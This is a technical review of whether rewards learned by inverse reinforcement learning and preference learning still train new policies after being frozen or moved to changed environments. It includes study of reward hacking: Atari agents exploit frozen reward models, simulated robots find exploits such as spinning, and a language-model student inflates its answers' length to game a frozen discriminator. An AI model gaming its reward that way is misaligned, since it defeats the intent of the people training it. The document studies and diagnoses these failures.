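Chen and colleagues prove that each PIRO reward update makes the expert's behaviour at least as likely as before, provided that every round computes the exact optimal policy for the current reward. Under that condition, the in-loop score would also be a retraining score. In practice, PIRO runs one round of SAC updates from the policy it already has, so the proof does not establish how well its rewards work for retraining.

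Chen and colleagues' comparison also shows how much in-loop scores can vary between papers. They re-ran f-IRL with the original demonstrations and settings, except for batch sizes and training steps. It scored −0.7 on HalfCheetah, where Ni and colleagues had reported about 11,500, and 244 on Walker2d, where they had reported about 4,800. If such changes can make a near-expert method useless before any retraining starts, a single failed retraining is weak evidence against a whole family of algorithms. In the same comparison, GAIL scored 3,536 on Hopper, close to the expert's 3,633, so its reward would have been an ideal candidate for retraining.

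Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, come closer to testing the reward alone. They learned a reward from the demonstrations without using the learner's policy. The reward is high for states and actions that the expert visits often. They then used it in two offline reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. On Hopper, one algorithm scored 108 with the learned reward and 111 with the true one, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. On a task where a robot hand uses a hammer, the other scored 117 with the learned reward and 71 with the true one.

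Since the reward isn't fitted to a particular policy, it should be about as useful for training a second agent as it was for the first. But these experiments didn't test this with a frozen reward, because the reward kept learning while the agent trained. Good scores on Hopper and the hammer task also show little about the reward, because behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, scored 109 and 114 on them. The evidence is better on a harder task, turning a tap, where cloning scored 20 and the better of the two algorithms scored 52 with the learned reward.

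The offline setting also avoids the hardest part of retraining, which is the poor early behaviour of a new policy. Azad and colleagues warn that their reward may overvalue behaviour far from the expert's and recommend it mainly for offline use.

For some newer methods, the two tests are hard to tell apart. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains each component once, in sequence, with no loop between reward and policy, so any policy trained on the finished reward is a new one. *IR³* (2026) recovers a reward from a language model's outputs by contrasting them with a baseline model's, then scores a policy trained on that reward. The policy earned 4.41 on the true reward, against 4.55 for the expert model and 2.15 for the baseline. This is a good result for a non-adversarial reward, but the comparison includes no in-loop policy,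 so it can't show a gap between the two tests.

### How strong the evidence is

The direct evidence against adversarial rewards on robots consists of five combinations of method and task. One is AIRL on HalfCheetah, where the policy trained alongside the reward was already poor. The other four come from a single GAIL-based baseline in one paper, with five runs each, and a modified version of that baseline did much better. The two non-adversarial methods passed in all eight of their combinations, but Ni and colleagues report no spread for the retrained scores.

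All of these robot tasks involve locomotion. Neither robot study retrained f-MAX-RKL or the original TRPO version of AIRL in an unchanged environment. AIRL is the most important omission because it is designed to leave a usable reward even when the policy matches the expert. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024), which builds on AIRL, says there is no guarantee that an agent will train properly from scratch on the final reward, though the shipping result shows that this sometimes works.

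These results give good reason to distrust a GAIL-style reward until someone has retrained on it, but not to assume that every adversarial reward will fail. A more decisive experiment would start with AIRL and GAIL policies that already match the expert, learn several rewards with each method, and train several new policies on each reward. This would distinguish chance failures in learning the reward from chance failures in retraining, which the published robot results cannot do.

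## What happens when the environment changes before retraining?

If a learned reward fails to train a good policy in a changed environment, it may be unable to train any new policy, even in the old environment, or it may work there but favour the wrong behaviour in the new one. Distinguishing these cases requires also retraining in the old environment, which several of the best-known transfer experiments did not do.

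### A robot that pours almonds

In *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), Finn, Levine and Abbeel ran an early test on a real robot, the PR2, which had to place a dish in a rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. Their method uses a form of maximum-entropy IRL to learn a cost, which is a reward with the sign flipped. People guided the robot's arm through each task 25 to 30 times (an appendix gives 20 for the dish).

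| Task | In-loop policy | New policy trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the dish | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 84.7% | 34% |

A dish counted as a success if it ended up unbroken in the correct slot. The pouring score was the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

The drop of about 50 points in the pouring comparison mixes the effect of freezing the cost with the effect of moving the cup. The in-loop policy had practised at the cup position where it was tested, and the cost kept updating while it practised. The new policy learned a new position from a cost that was already fixed. Finn and colleagues suggest that the practice improves the cost, because the demonstrations cover only a small part of the possible variation. A third score, for a new policy trained at the position where the cost was learned, would have separated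 the two effects.

The dish task's design also made transfer easier. Its cost function received the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so moving the slot hardly changed the inputs. In the pouring task, the network had to locate the cup from camera features.

Finn and colleagues conclude that the costs learned for complex skills tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, which makes them hard to optimise from scratch under new conditions. They recommend keeping the policy and discarding the cost. This is sensible when the task is to pour almonds into a cup in a fixed position, but each new position requires another round of cost learning.

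### How a correct reward becomes wrong

A reward can also fail after a change even if it is perfect in the original environment and the new policy optimises it exactly. Fu and colleagues show this with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The only action in A or B returns to S. With γ = 1, take the potential to be 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
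|---|---|---|
| Action a from S | 0 | +1 |
| Action b from S | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A | +1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, a round trip through A gives a total of 1 and a round trip through B gives -1. The expert always chooses action a, which is optimal under both, so we can't tell from its behaviour which reward is true.

Suppose the two actions are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. The shaped reward still gives 1 for action a, so a new policy trained on it still learns to choose a. Over ten round trips, it gets a learned return of +10 and a true return of −10. Choosing b would have given a true return of +10.

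The shaping fails because the table attaches the potential to the action instead of the state the action leads to. If the reward also depended on the next state, action a would earn −1 for arriving at B after the swap, and the new policy would switch to b. Potential-based shaping that uses the next state in this way is safe under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues state a theorem that a reward robust to every change of dynamics must depend only on the current state, but this is too strong for rewards that can also depend on the next state.

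Their concern still applies to rewards for state-action pairs, including the basic version of AIRL. Basic AIRL learns a score equal to the log-probability of the expert's action, so after the environment changes, it still gives higher values to the old actions, regardless of what those actions now do.

AIRL's remedy is to split the score into a reward g that sees only the state and a separate shaping term h:

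f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

At the optimum, f equals the expert's advantage. In a deterministic environment where the true reward r depends only on the state, this advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the optimal value function. If the environment's transitions link all the states closely enough, f can match this advantage everywhere only if g equals r plus a constant and h equals V plus a constant. The shaping then stays in h, so g can be used to train a policy in a different environment.

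### Mazes and a damaged ant

Fu and colleagues first tested this in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where they could compute optimal policies without trial-and-error training. After they replaced the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still produced optimal behaviour, but the state-action reward produced a policy only slightly better than choosing actions at random. Poor optimisation can't explain this failure. In theory, the same state-action reward would reproduce the expert's behaviour under the old transitions.

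They then ran two larger tests in simulation. In the maze, they moved the wall so that the agent had to go round it on the right instead of the left. In the other, they shrank and disabled two of a four-legged ant's legs. The scores are true returns averaged over five runs:

| Reward or policy | In-loop, intact ant | Disabled ant | Changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-action reward | 1,238.6 | −41.4 | −31.2 |
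| AIRL, state-only reward | 1,089.3 | 130.3 | −8.82 |
| GAIL (old policy, not retrained) | 1,358.7 | −58.8 | −29.9 |
| True reward | 1,537.9 | 315.5 | −8.45 |

The state-action reward scores higher in in-loop evaluation on the intact ant but lower after retraining on the disabled ant. A researcher who chose between the two versions by in-loop score would therefore pick the one that failed to transfer. The in-loop gap is wider on HalfCheetah, at 1,839.8 against 891.9.

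Part of the drop from 1,089.3 to 130.3 is due to the damage itself, because a damaged ant can't run as well. Training on the true reward with the same algorithm gave only 315.5, so the state-only reward achieved 41% of that score. Fu and colleagues don't report training a new policy on the intact ant, so some of the shortfall might have appeared without any damage. In the maze there was almost no shortfall.

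The GAIL row doesn't test Fu and colleagues' claim that GAIL's reward can't be re-optimised after a change, although they present their experiments as an illustration of it. They moved GAIL's finished policy into the new environment and never trained a new policy on its discriminator. The result shows only that a policy can fail to transfer, which is unsurprising for an ant that has lost the use of two legs.

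Ni and colleagues repeated the ant test, training the new policies with SAC. Their method, f-IRL, scored 141.1, and MaxEnt IRL scored 145.5. They could not reproduce AIRL's score, so they quoted the published 130.3. All three methods learned state-only rewards, and their scores are within about 15 points. This suggests that removing actions from the reward mattered more than which of these methods was used.

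Some of the other numbers in that comparison need care:

- The −29.9 given for GAIL on the ant is the maze score from Fu and colleagues. The ant score was −58.8. The conclusion is the same, since GAIL's policy failed on the ant either way.
- The 315.5 for the true reward matches the earlier paper's result, which came from TRPO. If SAC can get more out of the true reward, f-IRL's result is further from the achievable score than 141.1 out of 315.5 suggests.
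- An appendix raises f-IRL's score to 232.5, but this is the best single run, set beside the other methods' unchanged scores.

### Rewards that peak on the demonstrations

Even a state-only reward can fail if a new policy starts somewhere the demonstrations never went. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a point that has to move to the centre of a flat area. The four demonstrations approach the centre from different directions, forming an X.

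Maximum-entropy methods raise the reward on states the expert visits and lower it on states the learner visits. In this task they produced an X-shaped ridge of high reward, with uniformly low reward elsewhere. An agent that starts between two arms of the X gets almost the same reward whether it moves towards the goal or away from it, so its learning algorithm has no useful signal until the agent happens to reach the ridge.

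BC-IRL trains the reward differently:

1. The policy takes an update step that increases its return under the current reward.
2. The method measures the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's, in the states the expert visited.
3. It differentiates this error back through the policy update and adjusts the reward, so that the next update moves the policy closer to the expert.

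The method evaluates the reward by how well a policy trained on it performs. Because the policy explores during training, the reward also has to be useful away from the demonstrated paths. In the point task, the learned reward was a smooth bowl centred on the goal.

The study includes the control missing from the PR2 and ant experiments. It trains new policies both from the original starting positions and from new ones that don't overlap with them. The scores are squared distances from the goal at the end of a run, so lower is better:

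| Test | BC-IRL | AIRL | f-IRL | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-loop | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Retrained, original starts | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.07 |
| Retrained, new starts | 0.04 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 1.60 |

AIRL and f-IRL pass the ordinary retraining test but do much worse from new starting positions, so the change in starting positions explains the drop. Guided cost learning has a perfect in-loop score but already fails when retrained from the original starts, so its failure from new starts is weak evidence about transfer. The same problem might have contributed to the poor pouring result on the PR2, though the task and the training algorithm were very different.

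AIRL's 0.53 has a spread of 0.78, so it probably mixes successes with bad failures. The AIRL reward could still lead a policy to the goal. When Szot and colleagues trained for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the new policy got to 0.08, as close as in the original setting. The ridge in the reward led to the goal, but it gave little help to an agent that hadn't found the ridge yet.

A harder task used a simulated Fetch robot, whose arm had to reach a point in space. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 20 cm sides. Policies trained on the learned rewards for goals in the same cube succeeded 100% of the time with BC-IRL and 96% with AIRL. Szot and colleagues then enlarged the cube and compared training a new policy with simply keeping the old one:

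| Side of goal cube | BC-IRL, new policy | BC-IRL, old policy | AIRL, new policy | AIRL, old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 94% | 96% | 89% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 70% | 94% | 57% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 48% | 34% | 38% |

At 40 cm, seven-eighths of the goals lie outside the demonstrated cube, but a new policy trained on AIRL's reward still succeeds far more often than the old policy. At 55 cm, about 95% of the goals are outside, and training on AIRL's reward is no better than keeping the old policy. BC-IRL's reward still helps at that distance, although its result varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points. When the researchers removed the demonstrated region from the test, the success rates at 55 cm were almost the same, at 78% and 34%.

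These results limit the argument for state-only rewards. Removing actions from the reward's inputs prevents it from favouring movements that no longer work, but doesn't supply information about states missing from the training data.

### Better imitation and a worse reward

The algorithm that trains the in-loop policy can also affect whether the reward transfers. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared SAC and PPO as policy optimisers for AIRL. In two mazes and on an intact ant, the SAC version learned faster and imitated the expert better over the same number of steps.

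The study then tested the rewards from each version in five transfers, training new policies on each reward with both SAC and PPO. Three transfers were between mazes with different walls, one was to the disabled ant, and one was to an ant with legs twice as long. Policies retrained with SAC on the PPO version's rewards performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward in all five transfers. Policies retrained on the SAC version's rewards did poorly with either algorithm. Because retraining with SAC worked well with only one set of rewards, the retraining algorithm alone can't explain the failures.

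The PPO version of the reward was trained for 5 million steps in the mazes and 10 million on the ant, more than three times as long as the SAC version. The training times were chosen so that both in-loop policies would converge, but the longer training may also have improved the PPO reward.

The proposed explanation is that SAC's entropy bonus leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the old policy:

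γα · E[log π(a′ | s′)]

The old policy was adapted to the old dynamics, so this term may mislead a new policy under different ones. A later version of the paper keeps this theorem, but the difference between SAC and PPO is less clear than the theorem implies. AIRL's usual training reward already contains −log π, which acts as an entropy bonus under either algorithm.

The follow-up by Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the five transfers with more baselines and gives another explanation. SAC reuses data from earlier policies, and Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that correcting for this adds variance and makes reward learning unstable. The correction weights each action by how much more likely the current policy is to take it than the earlier policy was. Standard SAC doesn't use these weights, though, and the experiments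 don't measure the variance.

A third possibility is that the transferred reward had become flat. Both papers describe transferring AIRL's whole training reward, log D − log(1 − D), instead of only the state-only part g. The whole reward becomes flat once the learner matches the expert. If the code follows this description, the SAC version may have ended with a less useful reward because it imitated the expert better. Repeating the transfers with g alone would test this.

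Zhang and colleagues also argue that AIRL itself isn't the obstacle, because demonstrations in one environment are almost always enough to identify a state-only reward. Their condition is that rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. They prove that large random matrices satisfy this condition with high probability.

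But the condition can't be sufficient. If every action in the original environment has the same effect, every policy is optimal under every state-only reward, so the expert's choices carry no information about the true reward. P can still satisfy the rank condition, because it is an average over actions and doesn't show whether their effects differ. A reward learned in this environment could be badly wrong in another where the actions' effects do differ.

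### Planning for the change

If demonstrations in one environment are consistent with several rewards, demonstrations in another can rule some of them out. In the three-state example, an expert shown the swapped actions would choose b. The shaped reward favours a, so this one demonstration rules it out.

Expert demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments they come from. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations across all the available dynamics to get a reliable initial estimate, then choose the dynamics expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, and its rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In their experiments, the method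 needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward.

Without more demonstrations, a researcher has to choose among the rewards that fit the existing ones. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses a kind of average, called a centroid, of the compatible rewards. It compares this with planning on an arbitrary compatible reward and with copying the expert's policy directly. In its example, the copied policy can behave meaninglessly in the new environment even when the start state is the same.

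Some recent evidence for transferable rewards is less direct. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* describes its rewards as transferable after reporting good control results in a maze and a simulated kitchen. For two other tasks, pushing an object and turning a pen in a robot hand, it tests only whether the reward can separate good trajectories from bad ones. A reward could pass this test and still fail to train a new policy, because the policy's early mistakes may not resemble either the good or the bad trajectories.

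Another option is to use the new environment while learning the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track before a car drives on city streets. The usual method estimates a reward from the track demonstrations and freezes it before training for the city. The paper argues for a coupled method that takes the city into account during reward learning, even though all the demonstrations come from the track. The PR2's in-loop policy had a similar advantage when it trained at the new cup position. But success in an environment used to learn the reward doesn't test whether that reward transfers to an unseen one.

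## Do rewards learned from preference comparisons fail in the same way?

Rewards learned by comparing behaviour also fail to train new policies in some tasks, but the cause must be partly different because these methods have no discriminator to flatten the reward as the policy improves. Most of the known failures look like coverage problems, where the data used to learn the reward includes too little of the behaviour a new policy will pass through.

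### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often tell which of two attempts at a task is better, even when they couldn't demonstrate the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses such judgments in a training loop like the IRL loop, but updates the reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips from the current policy's trajectories and picks the better clip in each pair. The method then fits the reward to all the comparisons collected so far.

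The fitting uses the Bradley–Terry model, which converts rewards into the probability of a choice. If R(σ) is the total learned reward over a clip σ, the probability that the person prefers clip σ₁ to clip σ₂ is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / (exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂))

Suppose a clip of careful driving has a total reward of 2 and a clip of tailgating has a total of 1. The model then predicts that the person picks the careful clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward until the model's predictions fit people's choices. In simulated studies, the choices usually come from the true reward instead of a person.

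A preference comparison records which of two clips is better, regardless of who produced them, and careful driving stays better than tailgating however skilled the policy becomes. Early comparisons also stay in the dataset, so training keeps correcting the scores the reward gives to early mistakes. If these rewards still fail in retraining, adversarial training against a discriminator can't fully explain retraining failures.

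### Early results from Atari games

Christiano and colleagues found a related problem when they fitted the reward only to comparisons from the beginning of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They explain that the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so early comparisons capture only part of the true reward. This wasn't a retraining test, because the reward was never fitted to the later comparisons that would normally be collected during training.

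Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested retraining on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The agents trained alongside the reward model started from human demonstrations and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons per game. For each game, they froze the reward from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent trained on the finished reward from its first step, which should have made learning easier. That reward also came from the best run, while the in-loop score was an average over runs. Yet the new agent never did significantly better than the in-loop agents, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

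In those three games, the new agent's learned return rose sharply while its game score collapsed. The agent was therefore optimising the learned reward successfully, but through behaviour that the reward overvalued. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploits of this kind only when the reward was frozen. During normal training, an exploit soon appears in the clips shown to the annotator, who marks it as bad, and the next update lowers its reward. In adversarial imitation, updates to the discriminator protect the policy trained alongside it in much the same way.

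On Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward had matched the true reward well on the in-loop agent's play, so checking it on that play would not have exposed the problem. The three games with large drops are also the three that the researchers added because exploration is especially hard in them. This is consistent with a coverage problem, but the experiment used only one frozen reward per game, so we can't tell from it how often such failures occur.

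### Better in-loop policies and worse retrained ones

McKinney and colleagues looked for a cause in how the comparisons are collected. On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the in-loop policy trained between rounds of comparisons. Its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, always with 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds. For each training budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

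Larger budgets improved the in-loop policy but made the retrained policies worse, so the in-loop score again favours the less useful rewards.

The proposed explanation is that when a policy improves quickly, the comparisons are concentrated on high-reward behaviour. Both training budgets have the same number of comparison rounds, so the policy trains for 20,000 steps between rounds under the 1-million-step budget and 160,000 under the 8-million-step budget. In the first 320,000 steps, the smaller budget therefore includes 16 rounds, or about 640 comparisons, and the larger budget only 2 rounds, or about 80. McKinney and colleagues plotted an example dataset from each budget. The clips from the larger budget clustered at high true reward, while those from the smaller budget covered the range more evenly.

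They suggest that the reward then overfits to differences between good clips and poorly guides a policy that starts out moving at random. This resembles the forgetting that Fu and colleagues described in IRL, except that the old comparisons are still in the dataset but are outnumbered.

The explanation is plausible but not established. A larger budget also optimises the policy harder against each intermediate reward, which could affect the final reward in other ways. A direct test would keep the large budget and add more comparisons of clumsy early behaviour, but the paper doesn't include one.

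The budget effect also didn't appear in a grid world where the agent had to reach one corner of a 10-by-10 room. More training helped both policies at first and then made little difference, and the retrained policies did slightly better than the in-loop ones. The retrained policies didn't get worse even after 400,000 steps, when the learned reward began to move away from the true one according to EPIC, a measure of distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scale.

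McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment, the in-loop policy either finds the optimum for every reward or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether. In the first case, there can be no gap between the in-loop and retrained policies.

The evidence for the budget effect comes only from one simulated robot, with simulated choices and a true reward that is essentially linear in the reward network's inputs. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Atari failures have the same cause.

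### One reward network or five

A second grid experiment shows how a learned reward can go wrong where data are scarce. The "stay inside" environment is a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. The in-loop policy mostly stays there, so few comparisons involve the outside half. The reward network's outputs for the outside half are therefore largely unconstrained, and some cells get a high reward by accident.

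Over 20 runs with a single reward network, some retrained policies did substantially better than their in-loop policies, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues computed the retrained policies directly from the learned reward, so poor policy training can't explain the bad ones. When they averaged the outputs of an ensemble of five reward networks, every retrained policy did at least as well as its in-loop policy, while the in-loop policies hardly changed.

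Averaging helps because the largest errors have the most influence on an optimal policy. Suppose that each network's errors in unvisited cells are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and that the policy goes to an unvisited cell only if it is overrated by at least 10. A single network would overrate about 2.3% of cells by that much, or four or five cells out of 200. If five networks make independent errors, the standard deviation of their average is 2.2, and the expected number of such cells falls below 0.001.

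Reward networks trained on the same comparisons can share mistakes that averaging doesn't remove. Christiano and colleagues averaged three networks by default, but their agents still went wrong when the comparisons came only from early training.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

A reward can predict preferences very accurately and still train a bad policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to about 52,000 comparisons for each of three simulated-robot tasks. They then trained new policies on the finished rewards and, for comparison, on the true rewards:

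| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The accuracy figures come from held-out comparisons. On every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so the failures weren't due to weak optimisation. The comparisons came from a fixed dataset, so there was no in-loop policy to evaluate. The experiment therefore shows that the learned rewards were bad, but not that in-loop evaluation would have missed the problem.

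In the feeding task, almost all the recorded attempts approached the person's mouth from the front. A reward for keeping the spoon close to the mouth fits these attempts, but so does a reward for moving the spoon as far as possible in one direction. The learned reward was closer to the second, so the robot scored well by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speed, drastically improved the results in this task.

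*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, attributes such failures to a shift in distribution. The reward is accurate on the behaviour used to fit it, but optimisation produces different behaviour. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a theorem that connects the two. Let π be the starting policy, h the true reward and r the learned reward. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from π, which leads to the policy

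π_r ∝ π · exp(βr)

A larger β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation. If π picks outputs uniformly at random, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus of weight 1/β. The regret is how much lower π_r scores than π_h, the policy trained on the true reward, when both scores use the true reward minus the same penalty. The theorem gives an upper limit:

regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r)

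Here ρ is the distribution the labelled examples are drawn from, and the variance measures the reward's error on it. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of how often a trained policy produces an output to how often ρ does, taken over π_r, π_h and the policies trained on blends of the two rewards. The theorem assumes a finite set of outputs, exact optimisation and a ρ that can produce every output π can.

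A simple case from the same paper, with numbers filled in, shows how a small error in the learned reward can lead to a policy whose outputs are mostly bad. Suppose the starting policy produces a bad output once in 1,000 tries. The true reward is 0 for good outputs and −1 for bad ones. The learned reward is correct for good outputs but gives bad ones +1, so its mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs is 0.004. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds of a bad output by about 22,000, so the trained policy produces one 96% of the time.

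With ρ equal to the starting policy, C is about 957 and the theorem's upper bound on regret is 19. The actual regret is 1.6, which is more than the difference in true reward between a good output and a bad one. Labelling outputs from the starting policy might not reveal the error either, because a sample of 100 would include no bad output about 90% of the time.

The theorem applies most naturally to exploits like those in the Atari games, where the new agent successfully optimised the reward. It assumes that training reaches the optimum, so it doesn't cover the problem suspected on HalfCheetah, where the new policy may get such poor guidance at the start that it never comes close.

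Large errors in a learned reward don't guarantee that policies retrained on it will fail, either. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted a reward directly to true-reward values in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal block. The learned reward was about 1 when no goal block was visible and about 0 otherwise, which works because the agent covers the block when it arrives. Adding a second goal block changed the learned reward's values completely, but reaching a goal still earned slightly more than anything else. New policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

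### Pooling comparisons and restarting the policy

If poor coverage is the problem, keeping comparisons from every stage of training should help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this on language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers, fitted a reward to them and trained a policy on that reward. A much larger reward model replaced human judges and served as the true reward. Fitting the reward to the comparisons from all rounds gave consistently better true scores than using only the latest round or a sample from each round.

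They also varied where the policy started in each round. Restarting from the original model was most robust. A policy carried over from round to round learned to exploit the reward in the second round and never recovered. This is the reverse of HalfCheetah, where extra training in the loop helped the in-loop policy and hurt the retrained ones. The comparison isn't exact, because each variant generated its own answers for the preference data and so learned a different reward.

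The restarted language model also had an easier task than a new robot policy. It could already follow instructions, so it skipped the random early behaviour that McKinney and colleagues suspect causes failures. Good results from restarting a language model are therefore weak evidence that learned rewards can train policies that start from random parameters.

### A retraining success with a time limit

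In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) successfully trained new policies with preference-based rewards. Their method starts from a flawed reward written by a person and learns a correction from comparisons. In a traffic simulation, for example, the written reward favours high average speed, and self-driving cars can maximise it by blocking an on-ramp so that no other cars join the motorway.

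Policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards for traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions were near-optimal in all three tasks, with three random seeds each.

Two features of the method may have helped. Each comparison pairs a trajectory from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy, so the data never come only from the current policy. The method also discourages correcting the written reward where it already agrees with the preferences, which should preserve sensible scores where comparisons are few. But the retraining test didn't include rewards learned from scratch, so it can't show whether these features made the difference.

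Training the new policies for longer than in the original loop gave the same or better results for traffic and the pandemic, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend retraining for the same number of steps as in the loop.

Which of two rewards looks better can depend on how long the policy is trained. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares language models that judge answers, before and after extra training as judges. With judges that reason before giving a verdict, the policy trained on the judge with extra training peaked at a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained on the original judge was at 542.

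Limiting training to a fixed number of steps is an unreliable safeguard for the insulin reward. One reason to retrain is to use a more powerful training algorithm, which might reach the harmful stage in fewer steps.

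## What happens when a discriminator is frozen in language models and motion control?

Policies trained on a frozen discriminator have often gone wrong in both fields. Language models wrote far too much, and simulated humanoids moved unnaturally. The language-model results are weak evidence about retraining, though, because the researchers froze a discriminator fitted to an early policy instead of using the final discriminator. In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) did reuse finished discriminators to train new policies for a simulated humanoid, and these policies moved no more naturally than ones trained without any learned reward.

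### Three experiments with a frozen reward

Papers use "frozen" or "fixed" for three different experiments:

- **Early freeze.** The researcher fits a discriminator to the expert and one early policy, stops updating it, and then trains that policy further on it.
- **Final freeze.** The researcher runs the whole loop, keeps the last discriminator, and trains a new policy on it. Only this is the retraining test.
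- **Policy-free reward.** The researcher fits a model to the expert's data alone. No policy's behaviour goes into the reward, so there is no loop to finish or interrupt.

An early freeze and a final freeze can fail for opposite reasons, so a failure in one experiment is weak evidence about the other. With an early freeze, training starts with behaviour that the data cover and then moves away from it. In the driving example, a discriminator frozen while the car still swerves was not trained on the tailgating that comes later. With a final freeze, the new policy's first clumsy trips are already unlike the recent data, and the reward may also have become flat.

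### Language models that wrote too much

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its written answers. The small model, called the student, is the policy, and GPT-5-Chat is the expert. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. It learns to score the expert's answer to a prompt above the student's, using the Bradley–Terry formula from preference learning, and the student learns to write answers that score higher.

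Chi and colleagues compared two versions, both starting with one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's answers:

- In the frozen version, they held the student still, trained the discriminator on its answers for two passes through the data, and froze it. The student then trained on this fixed reward.
- In the co-trained version, the student and the discriminator updated together throughout.

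With the frozen discriminator, the student began to exploit the reward after about 300 training steps. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (word fragments), close to the 1,536-token limit, and no longer resembled the expert's. When the discriminator was trained alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

In this early freeze, the student started training as exactly the model that the discriminator had been fitted to, so unfamiliar early behaviour can't explain the failure. The failure came later, when the student found a kind of answer that the discriminator overrated and no update corrected the error.

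Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ran a similar comparison with a discriminator simple enough to inspect. Its only inputs are eight numbers per answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics, and the length. It is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, and the reward is log D. GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstration answers for either adults or children, and each audience had a separate discriminator. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model.

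The table shows the share of test prompts, excluding ties, on which another language model judged the trained policy's answer better than the original model's. "Fine-tuned" means the policy was first trained directly on the demonstrations.

| Starting model | Discriminator's inputs | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
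| Original | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Training on the frozen discriminator reduced the fine-tuned model's win rate against the original model from 79.0% to 58.1%, where 50% would mean parity. Updating the discriminator improved the fine-tuned model instead.

This happened because both length terms in the frozen discriminator had positive coefficients. During training, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged only 532. For the adult audience, that increase multiplies the odds of the label "expert" by about ten, counting only the length terms. By the end, the discriminator scored a random answer from the policy above a random expert answer about 92% of the time. When the discriminator was updated, the policy's average answer stayed near 648 tokens.

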